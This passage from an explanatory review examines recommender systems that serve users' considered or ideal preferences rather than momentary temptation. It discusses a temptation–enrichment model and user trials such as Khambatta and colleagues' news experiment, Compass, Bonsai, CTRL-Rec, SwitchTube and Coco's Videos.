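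In the model of Anwar and colleagues, a service can maximize plays using the choice score alone, without separating temptation from enrichment. The separate estimates become more useful for exploiting users when the service can change how it presents a film. A new poster that adds 2 points of temptation raises the choice score by 1.5 for a user with a λ of 0.25, but by only 0.5 for one with a λ of 0.75. A service that knows each user's λ can show its most tempting posters to the people least able to resist them.

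The same method could also benefit the user. If a better poster raised the documentary's temptation from 0 to 4, her chance of playing it would rise from 16% to 69%. With outside enrichment at 2, her expected enrichment would then be 6.15, above the thriller's 4.50. But she couldn't easily tell which of the two purposes a poster was serving.

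## Trials of recommenders built on considered preferences

Some researchers have asked users what they would ideally like, or what they want after some thought, and built recommenders based on the answers. These systems made recommendations to real people, whereas the enrichment model has so far recommended films only to simulated users. Most of the trials involve news, short videos or social media posts, and only one involves films.

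### An experiment with news articles

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on what people actually want with those based on what they would ideally want. In a training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, they answered "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" on a 100-point scale. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal preferences for ten of the articles from that person's "now" and "later" ratings of the other 42.

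In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave "now" and "later" ratings for the 42 articles. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get the article the models predicted she would most actually want, the one they predicted she would most ideally want, or a random one of the ten. The models inferred each person's ideal preference, which she never stated herself, from ratings she gave a few minutes earlier.

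The table compares the first two groups, counting only the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Except for the first and last rows, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
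| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but felt better off for reading them. All these differences are statistically significant, though the one for using the service again is small, and nobody paid anything.

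Everyone had to read the recommended article, even those who had turned it down. This stopped the two groups from differing in who read, but on a real service, people who skip an article get nothing from it. The formula for expected enrichment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that whatever people do instead would score 3 for feeling better off. Then the expected scores are

ideal: 0.40 × 3.91 + 0.60 × 3 = 3.36

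actual: 0.52 × 3.20 + 0.48 × 3 = 3.10

The advantage shrinks from 0.71 points to 0.26. This calculation uses the average scores of all readers, and readers who chose their article may have scored it differently.

The click rates are also hard to apply elsewhere. Participants had to choose between the "ideal" article and one picked at random from the ten, so they couldn't close the page and do something else. On a real service, more people might skip the "ideal" article, or skip both.

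The trade-off in this experiment was also fairly small. When Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on the training data, the "ideal" articles scored 15 points higher than the "actual" ones for ideal preference, but only 4 points lower for actual preference. A viewer choosing between a thriller she craves and a documentary she dreads gives up much more. The researchers also picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed widely, so the two kinds of recommendation would probably match more often in an ordinary catalogue.

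It is unclear how much the benefit depended on each person's own ideals. In the training data, the article with the highest average rating for ideal preference scored 65, and the personalized picks scored 68. The "ideal" model recommended personal finance tips more often, and a paternity scandal less often, than the "actual" model did. A service that showed everyone the same highly rated article might have done nearly as well, but the experiment did not test this.

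Each participant saw only one recommendation, so it was hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. But people may still say that finance tips left them better off because that is what finance tips are supposed to do. The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show whether anyone used the tips or still valued them a week later.

### Ideal preferences and advance choices

An advance choice settles what to watch, whereas an ideal preference is a judgement about what one would like to want. Both give a person some distance from the temptation of the moment, so both will often favour "should" films. But someone who would ideally want to watch opera may still pick a comedy for Friday because she expects to be tired or because her brother is visiting.

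A person's actual and ideal preferences can differ at the same moment. In the training study, people rated both for the same article in the same session, so a difference between the ratings isn't a change of mind. Ideal ratings also don't require people to give anything up. A participant could say she would ideally read all 52 articles, but a viewer who picks one film for Saturday evening can't watch another in that time. Ideal ratings may therefore overstate how much "should" content people would choose, even when choosing in advance.

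The "later" ratings are closer to an advance choice because they resemble adding a title to a watchlist. But the models used them together with the "now" ratings, so the recommendations' success doesn't show how much a watchlist alone reveals about someone's ideals.

*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) tested a different measure, members' own guesses of how they would rate particular films on MovieLens. A single guess predicted the later rating better than all the site's machine signals combined, and adding it to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter. A service could use such guesses to find films people will rate highly, although most members ignored the request for one. But a high guess, like the "aspirational" ratings at Netflix, may not mean that someone wants to watch the film tonight.

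### Prompts while people browse

Khambatta and colleagues collected ratings once, before making a single recommendation. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension of the same name that keeps asking people what they want while they watch YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users write what the researchers call reflective preferences, which people form by considering their goals and how they want to spend their attention.

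A user gives each preference a title, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the title into a list of topics, which she can edit. When a video might match one of her preferences, Compass prompts her to say whether she wants more like it. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest avoiding video games. It occasionally shows her a summary of what she has been watching and suggests new preferences based on it.

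Compass removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user sees them. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the user's feed over 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it finds matching videos and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab. This automates the deliberate clicking that some people already use to steer their recommendations. If YouTube's algorithm is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos directly into the feed.

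The researchers tested Compass with 15 people in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a version without prompts, in which they had to open a separate page to change a preference or realign the feed.

| Average per person | Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
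| Share of watch time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds. They gave higher ratings for time well spent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and the two groups saw similar amounts of the content they wanted to avoid.

Unlike the readers in the news experiment, these viewers could swipe past anything they didn't want. They watched much of what Compass showed them, and the matching videos made up a somewhat larger share of their watch time than of their feed. But most of the difference in watch time between the groups comes from how many matching videos each group saw.

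Both groups could write preferences, so the trial tests the prompts and automatic adjustments, not whether a feed based on reflective preferences is better than ordinary YouTube. The preferences also weren't necessarily for "should" content. People asked for more of the sitcom *Malcolm in the Middle*, Champions League football and New York restaurants. They may well endorse watching these on reflection, but a feed that matches such preferences isn't evidence that they have overcome a want/should conflict.

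Compass's advantage might also be smaller in a longer trial. The other group's feeds started far behind and hadn't caught up by the end, but they improved by about 6 percentage points more per session. Barua and colleagues recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth, paid them $80 and interviewed them afterwards, so some may have wanted to please the researchers. That is more likely to have affected their ratings than to have changed the makeup of their feeds. The researchers call the results suggestive.

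### Feeds and films on request

Other systems let people describe what they want in a sentence or two. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) built one, *Bonsai*, for the social network Bluesky. A language model turns the user's description into a list of sources and rules, then scores each post from 0 to 10 against them. The user can edit the rules at any time.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, built 36 feeds and used the system for a median of 11 days. For 15 of the feeds, they asked the system to reduce or remove some kind of content, such as "outrage-farming" posts. One participant appreciated being able to like or repost something without worrying that it would change her feed. Separate annotators judged 70% of a sample of posts to be relevant to the users' instructions.

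Participants said they discovered new content and avoided posts they disliked, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. The trial had no comparison group, and its evidence about benefits comes mainly from interviews with people the researchers had paid $50. The trial shows that people can put their intentions into words and get a feed that roughly follows them, but it is still unknown whether they spent their time better.

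Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, tried written requests with films. Their method adds a term to the usual recommender score:

score = engagement score + w × match with the request

Here w is the weight on the request. In practice, the researchers combined two rankings instead of raw scores, and in the trial they gave the request nearly all the weight.

The participants were 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with written requests plus filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters alone. Average satisfaction was 5.7 out of 7 with written requests and 4.9 without. Participants marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that could easily be chance. They had already seen 5% of the films recommended with requests and 15% of those recommended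 without.

Participants did not watch any films during the trial, so marking a film as interesting is closer to saving it than to playing it. They wrote their requests while using the recommender, and a request for films like *Dune* may reflect their mood at the time as much as a considered preference. They could also tell which version had the new feature, which may have raised that version's ratings.

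People may also prefer a feed because it seems respectable. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults found feeds based on stated preferences more satisfying and more "socially appropriate". They also designed ideal news feeds for imagined people, which may have reduced the pressure to make themselves look good. But the news they thought a stranger should read may differ from what they would read themselves.

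### Limits and playlists chosen before watching

A choice made in advance can also limit what a service shows later. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) began with a survey of 606 American YouTube users. About half were trying to change how they used YouTube or planned to within a month. About a third of their goals were to watch less, and about half were to watch different things, such as fewer comedy videos and more educational ones.

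The researchers then built an app with two modes for watching YouTube. Focus Mode opens with a search box, and Explore Mode opens with recommendations. 46 people who wanted to change their habits tried three versions for a week each: one with only Focus Mode, one with only Explore Mode, and one that let them switch. The version with switching gave them a greater sense of agency and satisfaction, and they felt it fitted their goals better.

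Someone who opens Focus Mode to find a programming lesson chooses in advance to avoid a page of tempting recommendations, though she can switch modes at any time. The participants watched real videos in daily life but used each version of the app for only a week. They had also volunteered because they wanted to change, so they may have been inclined to report that the app helped.

Stricter limits don't always last. Lukoff and colleagues describe an earlier system, HabitLab, whose users tended to start with difficult restrictions and gradually move to easier ones. Limits can still work when people choose them selectively. El Malki and colleagues describe MyTime, a tool that let people set schedules for their apps. It led them to spend 21% less time on apps they considered a poor use of time, while their use of the apps they valued stayed the same.

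The trial closest to scheduled viewing involved preschoolers. Hiniker, Heung and colleagues (2018), in *Coco’s Videos*, gave 24 families a tablet app in which children aged three to five, sometimes with a parent, set a time limit, chose what to do afterwards and built a playlist that fitted the limit. The app then played the videos in order. Each family used three versions for a week each, which differed only in what happened when the playlist ended:

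- The neutral version showed the child's planned next activity and a button for starting again.
- The autoplay version also started playing more videos in a corner of the screen.
- The lock-out version showed the next activity but blocked the app for three minutes.

Autoplay made children watch for longer, made them less likely to stop on their own and led parents to step in more often. The lock-out didn't reduce viewing time, so removing autoplay helped these children more than enforcing their plans did. The researchers could measure what happened at the end of each playlist, and preschoolers are unlikely to have changed their viewing to please the researchers, although parents knew they were in a study. But the children made their plans just before watching, so the trial can't show whether they would keep to plans made days earlier.

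None of these trials tested a prominent watchlist row, or asked adults to pick a film days ahead and then listed it first on the chosen evening. Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could give standing instructions, such as no political content after 8 p.m., but their film trial tested only requests for immediate use. Khambatta and colleagues propose, but didn't test, letting people set how often a service recommends particular kinds of content. Someone could then ask for more articles on retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, regardless of what she clicks on.
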